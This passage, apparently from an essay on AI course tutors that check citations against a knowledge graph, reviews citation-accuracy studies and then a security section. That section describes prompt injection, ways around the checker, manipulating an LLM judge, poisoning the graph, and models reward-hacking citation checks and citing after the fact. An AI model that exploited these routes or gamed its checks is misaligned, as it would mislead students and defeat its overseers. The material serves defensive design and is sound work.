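*Towards Verifiable Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models cite a knowledge graph. The researchers called the task Knowledge-aware Language Model Attribution, or KaLMA, and built 1,085 pairs of biographical questions from WikiData, a public graph. For each question, a program retrieved facts about the people named in it and put them in the prompt as triplets. The model had to cite triplets such as "Artemisia Gentileschi, place of birth, Rome" in its answer. It was supposed to add [NA], for "not applicable", to any sentence that needed a fact the graph lacked.

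A citation counted as correct if all three parts exactly matched a retrieved triplet, which is close to an identifier lookup. An entailment classifier separately tested whether each citation was aligned with its sentence. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Citations matching the graph | Citations aligned with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| ChatGPT | 94.8% | 84.5% |
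| LLaMA-13B | 71.7% | 62.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.2% | 47.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 59.0% | 66.9% |

A lookup would have rejected 2.4% of GPT-4's citations, while the classifier flagged 8%. For LLaMA-7B, the figures were 30% and 52%.

The classifier's test was also lenient because it checked whether the sentence implies the citation, not the reverse. A sentence such as "Artemisia Gentileschi, who was born in Rome, taught Caravaggio" implies the triplet about her birthplace, so it would pass even though the triplet doesn't support the claim about Caravaggio. Human annotators checked 100 sentence-citation pairs from each of three models, and their approval rates were only two to three points lower than the classifier's, but they too may have accepted citations that supported only part of a sentence.

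The team then removed up to three of the facts needed for each answer, out of 6.8 on average. The share of citations matching the graph fell only slightly, from 95.5% to 93.9%. The share of needed facts that the answers cited fell from 57.1% to 20.4%, partly because a model can't validly cite a fact that has been removed. A teacher who monitored only the rate of valid citations would not notice that almost half of the relevant material was missing.

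Sentences with the [NA] mark covered only about 15% of the missing facts. This figure is somewhat harsh, since an answer that left out a missing fact also scored zero for it. Still, it suggests that models may seldom use the "none" value proposed earlier for constrained decoding, at least if they resemble the ones from 2023.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, used graphs to test the programs that judge support. Their benchmark, CAQA, contains 161,100 examples and needed no manual labelling. A program starts with a question and the triplets from which its answer follows, then edits the triplets to produce four kinds of evidence:

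- Unedited triplets support the answer.
- Deleting one triplet leaves partial support.
- Swapping the answer for another entity of the same type creates a contradiction.
- Unrelated triplets about the same starting entity make the evidence irrelevant.

ChatGPT then rewrites the triplets as prose. The program knows which edit it made, so it also knows the right label.

Partial support was the hardest category. In one example, the answer says Heath Ledger plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited text says only that he stars in it. Hu and colleagues tested 25 automatic evaluators, and all of them did poorly on such cases without further training. After fine-tuning on CAQA, most of the language models had F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses, above 90% in every category. Some of that gain may come from learning to recognise the edits, because the same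 procedure produced the training and test examples. But the fine-tuned models also outperformed specialised evaluators on a separate dataset.

A developer could apply the same edits to a course graph and train a semantic check on the course's material. The graph would need to contain full statements. Most of Syed's graph consists of relations between bare symbols, and deleting one of these gives a classifier little to learn from.

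### Legal research tools and the promise of linked citations

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, audited products that lawyers were already paying for, whereas KaLMA and CAQA are research benchmarks. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, to rule out choosing questions after seeing the answers. In spring 2024 they put the questions to three research tools and graded the answers by hand. A fourth person, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of them.

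LexisNexis advertised its tool, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". When it released a new version after the tests, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". As Magesh and colleagues point out, this can be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that linked *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would keep the promise. An identifier lookup offers the same guarantee, and the results show how much it leaves open:

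| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Wrong or misgrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

An incomplete answer is a refusal or a correct answer without citations. A misgrounded answer is correct but cites a source that does not support it. The last column also includes false answers, so it isn't a rate of bad citations. The tools did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, but they would often have misled a lawyer who trusted the links.

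Each percentage is the share of answers with at least one error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so its higher rate may partly reflect that it made more claims.

In many of the errors, the cited case was real but contradicted the claim. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* for the view that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was potentially unenforceable, but that decision reversed a trial court that had taken this view. An appeal decision usually describes the ruling it overturns, so a test of word overlap like CiteGuard-RAG's would probably pass such a claim. The same problem arises when textbooks state a common misconception to correct it. A graph that stores the misconception as a node should label it as false so that a program can reject it as support.

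Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations in a second pass and suppresses those to overruled cases. If so, a filter meant to protect readers removed the citation that would have exposed the error. A course that excludes superseded definitions from the accepted set could cause the same problem if the checker deletes the bad citation and keeps the sentence. The checker should reject the whole claim instead.

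### Medical answers and the unit of counting

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, replaced most of the hand grading with a program called SourceCheckup. The prompts in the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), show how it works. A model writes a question from a medical text, and the model under test answers in two or three sentences, with web addresses for every medical fact. The program splits the answer into separate facts and has GPT-4 judge whether the cited pages contain each one. GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time.

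Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a discussion of health misinformation, notes that valid links did not ensure full support, even for models with retrieval. But most of the tested models had to recall web addresses from memory, so the upper end of the range is weak evidence about a tutor that receives its sources in the prompt.

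The 50% to 90% range is a share of responses, but *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a share of citations. The difference is large. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported by its source, independently of the others, an answer with six claims is fully supported only 74% of the time. The rate per answer applies to a checker that rejects the whole draft for one bad claim, and the rate per claim applies to one that deletes only the bad claims.

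### A claim-by-claim audit from 2026

Yuan and Wang (2026), in *L-MARS*, come closest to counting what a lookup would miss. They had GPT-5.4-mini answer 100 questions from the American bar exam using three web search systems. The first searched once before answering. The second searched up to three times, stopping when a judge model found the evidence sufficient. The third did the same and also replaced broken links after writing a draft. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split the answers into claims and compared each claim with its cited source.

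| Claims | One search | Repeated search | With link repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 202 | 82 | 211 |
| Source missing or unreachable | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| Source real, claim unsupported | 303 | 336 | 210 |
| Source real, partial support | 13 | 40 | 15 |
| Source real, full support | 64 | 147 | 135 |
| Reported total | 589 | 621 | 576 |

(The counts for repeated search add up to 620.)

Suppose a checker required a citation for every claim and looked up each source. It would pass 380 claims from the single-search system, of which only 64 (17%) had full support, and 523 from the repeated-search system, of which 147 (28%) had full support. The repeated-search system made 473 claims that lacked full support, and the checker would pass 376 (79%) of them. That 79% is the quantity $b$ from the formula for errors among delivered answers, measured on claims instead of whole drafts.

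In a test of link repair, a program that fixed only missing sources cut the share of unreachable citations from 2.4% to 0.9%, but the combined score for citation support did not improve by a statistically reliable amount. If the program found no replacement that supported the claim, it removed the citation, which helps explain why uncited claims rose from 13% to 37%. A tutor's checker would have to reject those claims for lacking a citation.

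The absolute rates are uncertain because the grader was a language model. Yuan and Wang had a person label 65 claims without seeing the grader's verdicts, and agreement was below the minimum they had set in advance, so they rely only on comparisons between systems. They also prompted the answering model to use the retrieved sources "together with your legal knowledge", which encourages claims that no source supports. A tutor's prompt would normally forbid this.

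The 17% to 33% in Magesh's study is the share of answers that were false or misgrounded, most of which could have had working links. Yuan and Wang describe it as a rate of hallucinated citations and note that their own rates of unreachable sources are far lower, but the two measures are not comparable.

The type of question made a large difference. Yuan and Wang also tested 50 questions about recent legal changes, where the answer is usually stated in a source. With one search, 75% of the cited claims had full support, compared with 17% on the bar exam, where the model has to apply a rule to a new situation. When GPT-5.4-mini used its own built-in web search on the 50 questions, the share was 23%, although 1.2% of its claims cited unreachable sources. The grader may have missed some support because it had to fetch the cited pages again, and a web page can change or load incompletely.

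Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for research problems. They confirmed no invented citations among the 22 they extracted, though six remained unresolved. Yet every proof depended on at least one claim that the model had not justified. In one, the model called a false statement "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" without citing anything. A rule that every claim needs a citation would catch that sentence if the program recognised it as a claim.

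In other proofs, the model applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold. A tutor could make the same error by citing a node about convergence on convex functions to explain the training of a neural network, whose loss is generally not convex. Eight proofs by one model are not enough to establish how common this error is, but the test set for a mathematics course's semantic check should include such cases.

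### Citations chosen after the answer

Even a citation that supports its claim may misrepresent how the model reached the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. For example, a model answering from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". If the model instead cites one that supports the answer, the citation is correct but still post-rationalized.

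Some systems work this way by design, because they write the answer first and search for supporting sources afterwards. Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, which has a better chance of citing faithfully because it reads the retrieved documents before it answers. They had it answer questions with citations, then appended a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to another document that gave the phrase no factual context. The phrases were typically two to four tokens. They then ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for the phrase, it was probably matching words instead of citing the document it had used.

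The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the team had picked the document at random. The rate was 57% when the model had rated the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The team tested one model and planted the phrases to provoke the error, so these figures do not mean that half of all citations in ordinary use are unfaithful. The higher rates are also harder to interpret than the 12%, because a relevant document with the answer appended may look like a reasonable source. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that adding text could change how the model reaches its answer, and that only examining its internal states could settle the matter.

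A citation checker can encourage post-rationalization, because a model retrying after the error "claim without citation" is prompted to find a source for something it has already written.

A developer can change the graph to test whether the tutor uses the sources it cites, which the checker cannot do. Wallat and colleagues suggest that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a faithful model should change either its statement or its evidence. In a test copy of the optimization course, a developer could replace $\kappa = L/\mu$ with $\kappa = \mu/L$ and ask for the definition of the condition number. If the tutor still answers $L/\mu$ and cites the altered node, it is answering from memory. The developer should repeat the question several times with each version, since a model's answers vary even when the graph stays the same. The test is most useful for definitions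 that differ from the usual ones.

### How far the rates carry over to a course graph

Rates of unsupported citations range from 8% for GPT-4 in KaLMA to about 80% for the single-search system on the bar exam. A course tutor could have a rate almost anywhere in that range, depending on its knowledge graph and what students ask.

There are good reasons to expect a lower failure rate than in law or medicine. A course has one syllabus, so the tutor doesn't need to work out which source has the final say, as a legal tool must with courts. A node is much shorter than a court decision or a web page, so it is harder to misread and easier for a program or a teacher to compare with a claim. KaLMA is the closest of these tests to a tutor with a graph. GPT-4 did well on it in 2023, and newer models should do better. Eswaran and colleagues cite an evaluation in which retrieval systems gave correct citations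 in most cases, although longer answers were less completely sourced.

Curation alone does not solve the problem. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on guidance that the publisher's own lawyers have written and selected, much as a course graph contains only what a teacher has approved. It left 62% of the questions without a complete answer. Close to half of the remaining answers were wrong or misgrounded, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI, which searches a far larger collection. The audit's questions covered law in general, which put a specialised collection at a disadvantage. But students also ask questions that go beyond the graph, and a tutor then has to refuse or cite a node for a claim that the node does not support.

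Small graphs also store less explanation. A node may contain the present-value formula but not the reason a company would use a higher discount rate for a risky project. A good tutor has to explain such things, apply formulas to new cases and respond to mistakes. These tasks are more like the bar exam than a search for a recent rule. The model's training can also interfere. Magesh and colleagues warn that a legal model may apply a general rule that was common in its training data instead of the exception in the retrieved text. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a course has its own definition of $\kappa$.

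An audit of a tutor should therefore report definitions separately from explanations and applications. If 95% of citations for definitions support their claims but only 50% of those for worked explanations do, the combined average would mostly depend on the mix of questions the auditors included. A school might reasonably rely on a lookup for definitions, preferably with the node's text pasted in, and require a semantic check or a teacher's review for the rest.

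## Security when the prompt, the graph or the checker is attacked

The error rates so far come mostly from models that nobody was trying to mislead. But a student may want to mislead a tutor, for example to get a finished homework solution, and other people may be able to change the course material or the software. During an attack, delivered answers are guaranteed to have valid citations only if every answer still goes through the checker and nobody has altered the checker or its data.

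### Anderson's three requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances, some of whom might be hostile. It describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what that user may do. The system must always invoke the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

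A Honeywell computer of the time failed the first requirement. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but that protection was off whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The protection therefore also depended on the operating system, which, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to verify.

A tutor can fail in the same way if its main answers go through the checker but a hint button sends the model's text straight to the student. By Anderson's reasoning, any component exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable. A fixed set of hints written by a teacher could meet that standard, unlike a language model that generates hints.

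Several other routes around the checker are easy to overlook:

- An image can make a claim without words. If the model draws a chart in which present value rises with the discount rate, a checker that reads only text will not notice.
- A search tool or calculator may return results that the interface displays directly.
- If the server sends a draft to the browser and hides it until the check finishes, the unchecked text has already left the server.
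- The model may also write chat titles, suggested follow-up questions or email summaries.

Adding a separate check to each feature is fragile. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding assistants, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks were in individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the command line. In a tutor, only the checker should be able to send anything to the student's screen. A new feature then shows nothing until its developer connects it to the checker. For images, the simplest rule is to allow only pictures from the course material, each with its own node identifier.

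Tamper resistance depends on what the model and the students can access. If the tutor can run code, that code should run on a different machine from the checker. The set of accepted citations has to come from the search program and stay on the server between turns. Li and colleagues found that all three coding assistants they tested accepted a forged transcript entry as a user message when resuming a saved session. A tutor that stores its conversation history in the student's browser could have a similar weakness.

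An identifier lookup is small enough to verify, but it also relies on a parser, a database and a web server, so a review should cover the whole path from the model to the screen. Spending an afternoon trying to trick the tutor can't replace that review. Anderson makes this point about the teams that tried to break into computers at the time. If they failed, the system's security was still unknown.

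Anderson also doubted that developers could secure an existing system by adding protection later, which is what a citation checker does. But the study allows an exception for systems in which users can only submit queries. A tutor that only answers questions is close to that case, but it becomes much harder to secure if it also runs code, browses the web and sends email.

### What a student's prompt can change

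Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions its developer did not intend. It may come from the student or from a retrieved document. A firmer prompt can't rule it out, because the developer's rules, the student's question and the retrieved nodes all reach the model as one stream of text. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in a prompt meet none of the three requirements for a reference monitor. Syed concedes that a malicious user could override the grounding instructions in the TEAS experiment.

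The main security advantage of a fixed-rule checker is that it does not follow instructions in text. If a student tells the model that citations are unnecessary and it omits them, the checker still withholds the draft. If the draft states that the teacher has approved an exception, the checker treats that sentence like any other uncited claim.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for monitors that control an AI agent's actions. The proof holds however the model behaves, provided the monitor intercepts every action and identifies it correctly. In a tutor, the parser has to identify the claims in each draft. If the parser and the display program interpret the same draft differently, a student could see text that the checker never examined. The display program should therefore build the answer from the parsed claims, as VERITYGATE does.

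A manipulated model can still write harmful or false text with valid citations. It can attach a real node identifier to a false claim, or to every step of an assignment it writes for the student. Irvine notes in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* that the concept does not determine whether a policy is appropriate. A checker that enforces a citation rule does not prevent the model from doing a student's homework or using abusive language unless the developer adds rules for them.

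Monitors designed for AI agents don't fill this gap, because most of them guard actions such as sending data or changing files. *Kairos* (2026), for instance, does not cover harm in the text of the agent's reply, which is the main risk in a tutor. *Kairos* does require the monitor to tell the agent when it refuses an action, so that the agent does not continue as if the action had happened. Similarly, a tutor's conversation history should record the refusal that the student saw. If it contains the rejected draft instead, the model may later refer to an explanation that the student never received.

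### Using a language model as judge

A developer may have a second language model check whether the citations support an answer's claims, to catch false claims with valid citations. According to *Tether* (2026), many production systems for AI agents already use such a judge to review proposed commands.

The judge brings back part of the weakness that the fixed rule removed, because it has to read the draft, and a manipulated model can write a draft that influences the verdict. Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor in a coding assistant received text that the agent controlled. They tested whether such boundaries hold but did not measure how often attacks succeed.

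A developer can limit the damage by letting the judge reject drafts but never approve one that failed the lookup. An attacker who manipulates the judge then still has to get past the lookup. Showing the judge only the claim and the cited nodes, without the conversation, also helps, as does accepting only "supported" or "unsupported" as a reply. An entailment classifier is probably harder to manipulate because it does not take instructions, though unusual wording may still fool it.

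*Tether* separates the part that infers what a command does from the part that enforces the policy, and formally verifies the enforcement part. A tutor could be divided the same way, so that a small program makes the final decision and uses the judge's verdict as one input that may be wrong.

### Who can change the graph

Anyone who can edit the graph can change what the tutor teaches. If someone replaces the present-value formula in node FIN-0231 with $C(1+r)^n$, a model that follows its sources will explain that present value rises with the rate and cite FIN-0231. The answer passes the lookup, and it should pass a semantic check too, because the node supports the false claim. The graph needs at least as much protection as the chat window, because a false node affects everyone who asks about the topic, while a student's prompt usually affects only that student's conversation.

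A reasonable rule is to let teachers propose changes but require a second person to approve them. Student uploads, forum posts and the tutor's own notes from earlier conversations should stay out of the accepted set. *SoK*, a survey by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) of systems in which a model plans its own searches, lists memory poisoning among the main risks. In memory poisoning, false or malicious content enters the system's stored memory and influences later answers.

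A digital signature can show that the tutor is using an approved version of the graph. The reviewer signs the graph with a private key, and the tutor verifies the signature with the matching public key. Someone who alters the graph file but doesn't have the private key cannot produce a valid signature for it. The tutor should also check the version number, because an old graph with a known error still has a valid signature. The public key needs the same protection as the checker, or an attacker could replace both the graph and the key.

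Neither a digest nor a signature shows that the graph's contents are true, so reviewers need other ways to find errors. Syed reports that the software behind the TEAS graph always produces the same graph from the same document. A reviewer could therefore rebuild the graph from the course text and compare the two versions. This would reveal later edits, but not mistakes in the text or the extraction software.

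Some false nodes fail simple tests of their content. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, rejects values that are inconsistent with a physical model of the machine. Other monitors accept or reject a value based on its source. According to the paper, developers can run both kinds together because they reject different cases. A finance course could test that each present-value formula returns the payment at a rate of zero and a smaller amount at any positive rate. The altered FIN-0231 would fail the second test.

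If a false node gets through anyway, node citations make the error easier to repair. The teacher corrects the node, searches the log for every answer that cited it and notifies the students who received those answers. Repair is much harder if the error came from the model's training.

### Cordon-MAS: a defence against poisoned sources

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, tested a defence for the case in which false documents have already entered the collection. Its basic rule is that the model writing the final answer never reads the retrieved documents. The work is divided among four components:

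1. The Extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short structured claims. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes the triplet "Coltsfoot", "supports", "sleep".
2. The Auditor compares claims from different documents and rejects suspicious ones.
3. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient and consistent enough to answer the question.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

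The Auditor computes a risk score for each claim $c$:

$$R(c) = I(c)\,(1-S(c)).$$

$I(c)$ measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed, and $S(c)$ is the share of comparable claims from other documents that agree with it. The Auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support from other documents scores 0.9, so the Auditor rejects it. If 80% of the comparable claims agree with it, the score falls to 0.18 and the claim passes.

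The main test used five public question sets, with about 50 questions from each. Without a defence, the system endorsed the attacker's false claim in 27.5% of cases, as judged by a language model. The best existing defence reduced this to 14.3%, and Cordon-MAS reduced it to 2.1%. On two of the question sets, instructing the model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information lowered this rate from 34% to 24%, while Cordon-MAS lowered it to zero.

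However, Cordon-MAS refuses many legitimate questions. When there were no false documents, it answered about 49% of questions correctly and roughly 11% incorrectly, and left 40% unanswered. The undefended system answered every question, getting about 53% right and 47% wrong. Cordon-MAS also took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

The 2.1% figure is uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that the attack rate on one question set, SciFact, varied from 2.0% to 26.5% between runs with different random seeds. Attacks that used several documents did much better. When false documents supported one another, 70.3% of their claims passed the Auditor. In a separate test on SciFact, an attack using five documents that presented false claims as corrections of earlier research succeeded 26% of the time, despite an added check of whether claims were plausible.

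A course graph has the opposite problem, because true claims may lack support from other sources. If the graph comes from one textbook, each fact may appear in only one node. $S$ is then zero, and the Auditor would reject every true node with an influence above 0.65. A school could add a second, independent textbook, but two texts that copied the same mistake would still agree. For most courses, I would focus on controlling who can edit the graph. Yu and colleagues also recommend outside evidence, such as document signatures and records of where a source came from.

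### Training a model to pass the check

A checker can also become less effective without an attacker, because each retry gives a bad draft another chance to pass and students can add retries by asking again. If each bad draft independently has a 10% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, a student who asks five times and gets two drafts checked each time has a 65% chance of seeing an unsupported answer. The program should therefore log repeated requests after a refusal.

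Training can make the problem worse. Suppose a developer rewards the model with one point for each draft that passes an identifier lookup. When the graph doesn't cover a question, the model gets a point for citing a nearby node but nothing for an honest "none", so it learns to cite the node. Invented identifiers become rarer, but unsupported citations may become more common.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. The study put 900 questions to twelve open models, some trained only to predict text and others trained further to follow instructions and produce preferred answers. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before this further training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the further-trained models but not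 in the basic ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

Naboulsi also trained a scoring program on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Training with such a scorer would reward invented references.

Rewards may have caused the fabrication, but the study does not prove it. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The models may have been following the instruction to cite. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

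*ATTRICITE* (2026) does train a model with a citation reward. The model receives a passage with a missing citation, searches for papers and selects one. It makes eight attempts at each training passage, and the reward depends only on the final selection. The goal is to recover the paper that the original author cited, which is stricter than a lookup that would accept any real paper. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful reading, and *ATTRICITE* calls the target a proxy. Neither study measures how training against a citation checker affects the truth of a tutor's answers.

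A model can also learn during training to exploit loopholes that a reviewer missed. VERITYGATE accepts some types of claim without a citation, and a model rewarded for passing would probably make more of those claims. Naboulsi cites an audit in which Zhong and colleagues found that 16% of 1,968 tasks with hand-written verifiers were exploitable.

If a developer does train a model against the checker, the developer should reward refusals and penalize unsupported citations. Suppose an answer that passes the checker earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0.3, and teachers audit 5% of passing answers. If an unsupported answer that passes scores −20 when a teacher catches it, its expected reward is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-20) = -0.05$, so refusing earns more. This works only if the teachers judge support correctly.

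Developers can create the same pressure without training, by editing the prompt until more drafts pass or by choosing the model with the fewest refusals. Answers marked by teachers and kept out of training and tuning would show whether accuracy had also improved.

### Threats and controls

The table assumes a checker that requires a citation for every claim and looks up each identifier.

| Threat | What the checker stops | Other control needed |
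|---|---|---|
| A student's prompt overrides the model's instructions | Answers without valid citations | Separate rules for homework help and abusive content |
| The model writes false text with valid citations | Nothing | Semantic check, pasted definitions, teacher audits |
| Hints, images or tool results bypass the check | Nothing | A single exit to the student's screen |
| A draft manipulates a language model used as judge | Invalid citations, if the judge can only reject | Limited input to the judge, teacher audits |
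| Somebody alters the graph file | Altered files, if the checker also verifies a signature | Protected keys, version numbers |
| A reviewer approves a false node | Nothing | Second reviewer, content tests, a log for corrections |
| Somebody alters the checker or its accepted set | Nothing reliable | Separate machine, restricted access, code review |
| Training or tuning favours drafts that pass | Invented identifiers | Separate test answers marked by teachers, credit for declining |

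## What studies of students and readers show about citations and refusals

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a live experiment in which participants saw a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant to the answer and others random. Participants reported significantly more trust when an answer had citations, and even random citations raised trust.

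A random citation, like many that pass an identifier lookup, points to a real source that doesn't support the claim. If students react as these participants did, a lookup removes invented citations but leaves others that gain students' trust without supporting the claim.

In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The cause is unclear because the researchers recorded who checked instead of assigning people to check. Reading an irrelevant source may have lowered trust, or people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to check its citations.

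*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) has more encouraging results. When a model's answers came with sources, people were less likely to go along with wrong answers and more likely to go along with right ones. The paper presumes that junk sources or broken links would not help. The two results are compatible, because a relevant source gives readers something to compare the answer with, while a random one only makes the answer look researched.

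The same paper identifies inconsistencies in an explanation as another sign that an answer is unreliable, but a checker can accidentally remove them. Suppose an AI tutor writes that a higher discount rate raises present value and cites the formula. It then adds, without a citation, that 100 dollars due in ten years is worth 61 dollars today at 5% but only 39 dollars at 10%. The example is correct and contradicts the first claim. A checker that deletes uncited claims would remove the example and show the student only the false claim.

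Higher trust can outweigh a small drop in errors. Suppose 10% of a tutor's answers are wrong and students believe 70% of the wrong ones. Then 7% of all answers mislead a student. An identifier lookup might reduce the share of wrong answers to 8.6% (the first row of the earlier table of illustrative error rates). If a "verified" badge then raises belief in wrong answers to 90%, 7.7% of delivered answers mislead a student, up from 7%. If the checker instead cut the error rate to 2.3%, the same rise in belief would mean that 2.1% of delivered answers mislead a student.

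The label should therefore describe the test the program ran. "Source found in course notes" is accurate for a lookup, while "verified" suggests someone has confirmed the answer. CourseChat has a similar problem with the relevance score it displays for each source. According to Shapiro and Lindemann, the interface distinguishes this score, which describes how well a passage matches the question, from the probability that the explanation is correct.

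### How often readers open a source

A citation can expose a wrong answer only if the student reads the source. Readers of Wikipedia rarely do. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) found that readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page loads. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. Readers hovered over a footnote more often, at a rate of 1.4%. During the month of the study, nobody clicked on 93% of the 24 million web addresses that English Wikipedia cites.

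Students may open sources more often than Wikipedia readers do. Many people use Wikipedia to look up one fact, while a student revising for an exam has a reason to find the right page of the textbook. Opening a source in a tutor can also take less effort. In CourseChat, clicking a citation opens a card with an excerpt and any available chapter or page details, so the student doesn't have to leave the conversation. But if students opened sources at the same rate as Wikipedia readers, a class of 200 who received 50 answers each would open about 29 sources in total.

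Shapiro and Lindemann say a future evaluation should measure source use, so their pilot does not yet show how often students open the cards. Syed cites research finding that undergraduates overestimated their ability to spot AI errors and verified answers with inadequate methods.

Students who open the cited source may still miss an error. In an audit of ten live textbook requests, every citation that CourseChat returned led to its source, but only three replies were supported and two contradicted the source. The developers picked the requests to diagnose problems, so these are not typical rates. A student who opened the source after a contradictory reply would see a real passage on the right topic and might be reassured.

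A developer can print the cited node's text beside the claim so that students don't have to click the citation. This should help most with definitions. With a formula, students still have to work out, for example, that a larger $r$ in the denominator makes the result smaller, and those who can do that may not have needed the tutor's help.

### Questions, encouragement and invented examples

Good tutors do much more than state facts from the course. They also ask what would happen if a rate doubled, tell students that an attempt is nearly right, and make up numbers for examples, but a course graph has no node for most of these statements and questions.

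Syed treats invented examples as failures. Under the scoring rules in the TEAS experiment, an answer gets full marks only for "zero hallucination" and loses a point for a minor addition such as a made-up value. The 80-billion-parameter model lost a point for the five-feature regression mentioned earlier, although the judge gave the same answer full marks for its guiding questions. Without the deduction, it would have tied with the answer from the model that had the graph.

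In another case, a model illustrated $\theta$ with a linear regression that predicts $\hat{y} = \theta^T x$. The example is mathematically correct and shows a student what a parameter vector does. Syed acknowledges that the model invented it for clarity but counts it as a violation of verifiability. The TEAS framework is less strict than the scoring rules. It requires a tutor to distinguish what its sources state from explanations that go beyond them, which implies that a tutor may include both.

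Shapiro and Lindemann take nearly the opposite view. After their experiment with an entailment classifier, they warned that rejecting all text the sources don't entail "would suppress legitimate instruction". They want a tutor to distinguish between concepts the course supports, example values the tutor openly invents, facts the sources lack, and unjustified guarantees about the real world.

I think they are right about examples. A student who has just read a definition of present value may ask, "Can you show me that with numbers?" The tutor might choose a payment of 500 dollars due in three years at 8%, which is worth

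$$\frac{500}{1.08^3} = 396.92$$

dollars today. No course text needs to contain the 500 dollars, as long as the student can see that the tutor made it up. The formula does need a source, because a rule that exempted whole examples would let the tutor use the wrong one.

### Labelling the parts of an answer

The obvious reply is to label each part of an answer by type and require citations only for claims about the course. The other types then need tests of their own:

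| Part of the answer | Example | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Course claim | "Present value falls as the rate rises." | Valid citation and a check for support |
| Invented value | "Suppose you will receive 500 dollars in three years." | Wording that marks it as invented |
| Calculation | "That is worth 396.92 dollars today." | Repeat the calculation |
| Comment on the student's work | "You used the right exponent." | Compare with the student's work |
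| Question or encouragement | "What if the rate doubled?" | Make sure it contains no claim |

The weakness is that something has to assign the labels, and a tutoring model that labels its own text can put a claim in the wrong category. For example, "Well done for noticing that a higher rate raises present value" is encouragement, but it also confirms a false belief. If the model labels it as encouragement, the program doesn't require a citation.

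A separate program can assign the labels, but the same sentences will be hard to label. CourseChat already sorts students' messages into types such as social remarks, course questions and mixtures of the two. Fixed rules handle the obvious cases, and the 8-billion-parameter model that writes the answers classifies the ambiguous ones. Replies to social remarks carry no course citations. Labelling the tutor's sentences is probably harder, since one sentence can combine praise, a question and a claim.

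The checker then guarantees valid citations only for the sentences that the labeller recognised as claims. The safest default is to treat a sentence as a claim when its type is unclear, though this causes more refusals. For encouragement, a developer can avoid the labeller by letting the model choose from phrases that a teacher has written, such as "Good try, have another look at the exponent". The teacher would have to write these phrases carefully, because even this one implies that the exponent is wrong.

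### Judging a student's step

Comments on a student's work are the hardest case in the table because they depend on what the student did as well as on the course material. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge students' work in propositional logic, where students derive a conclusion from given statements by applying fixed rules one step at a time.

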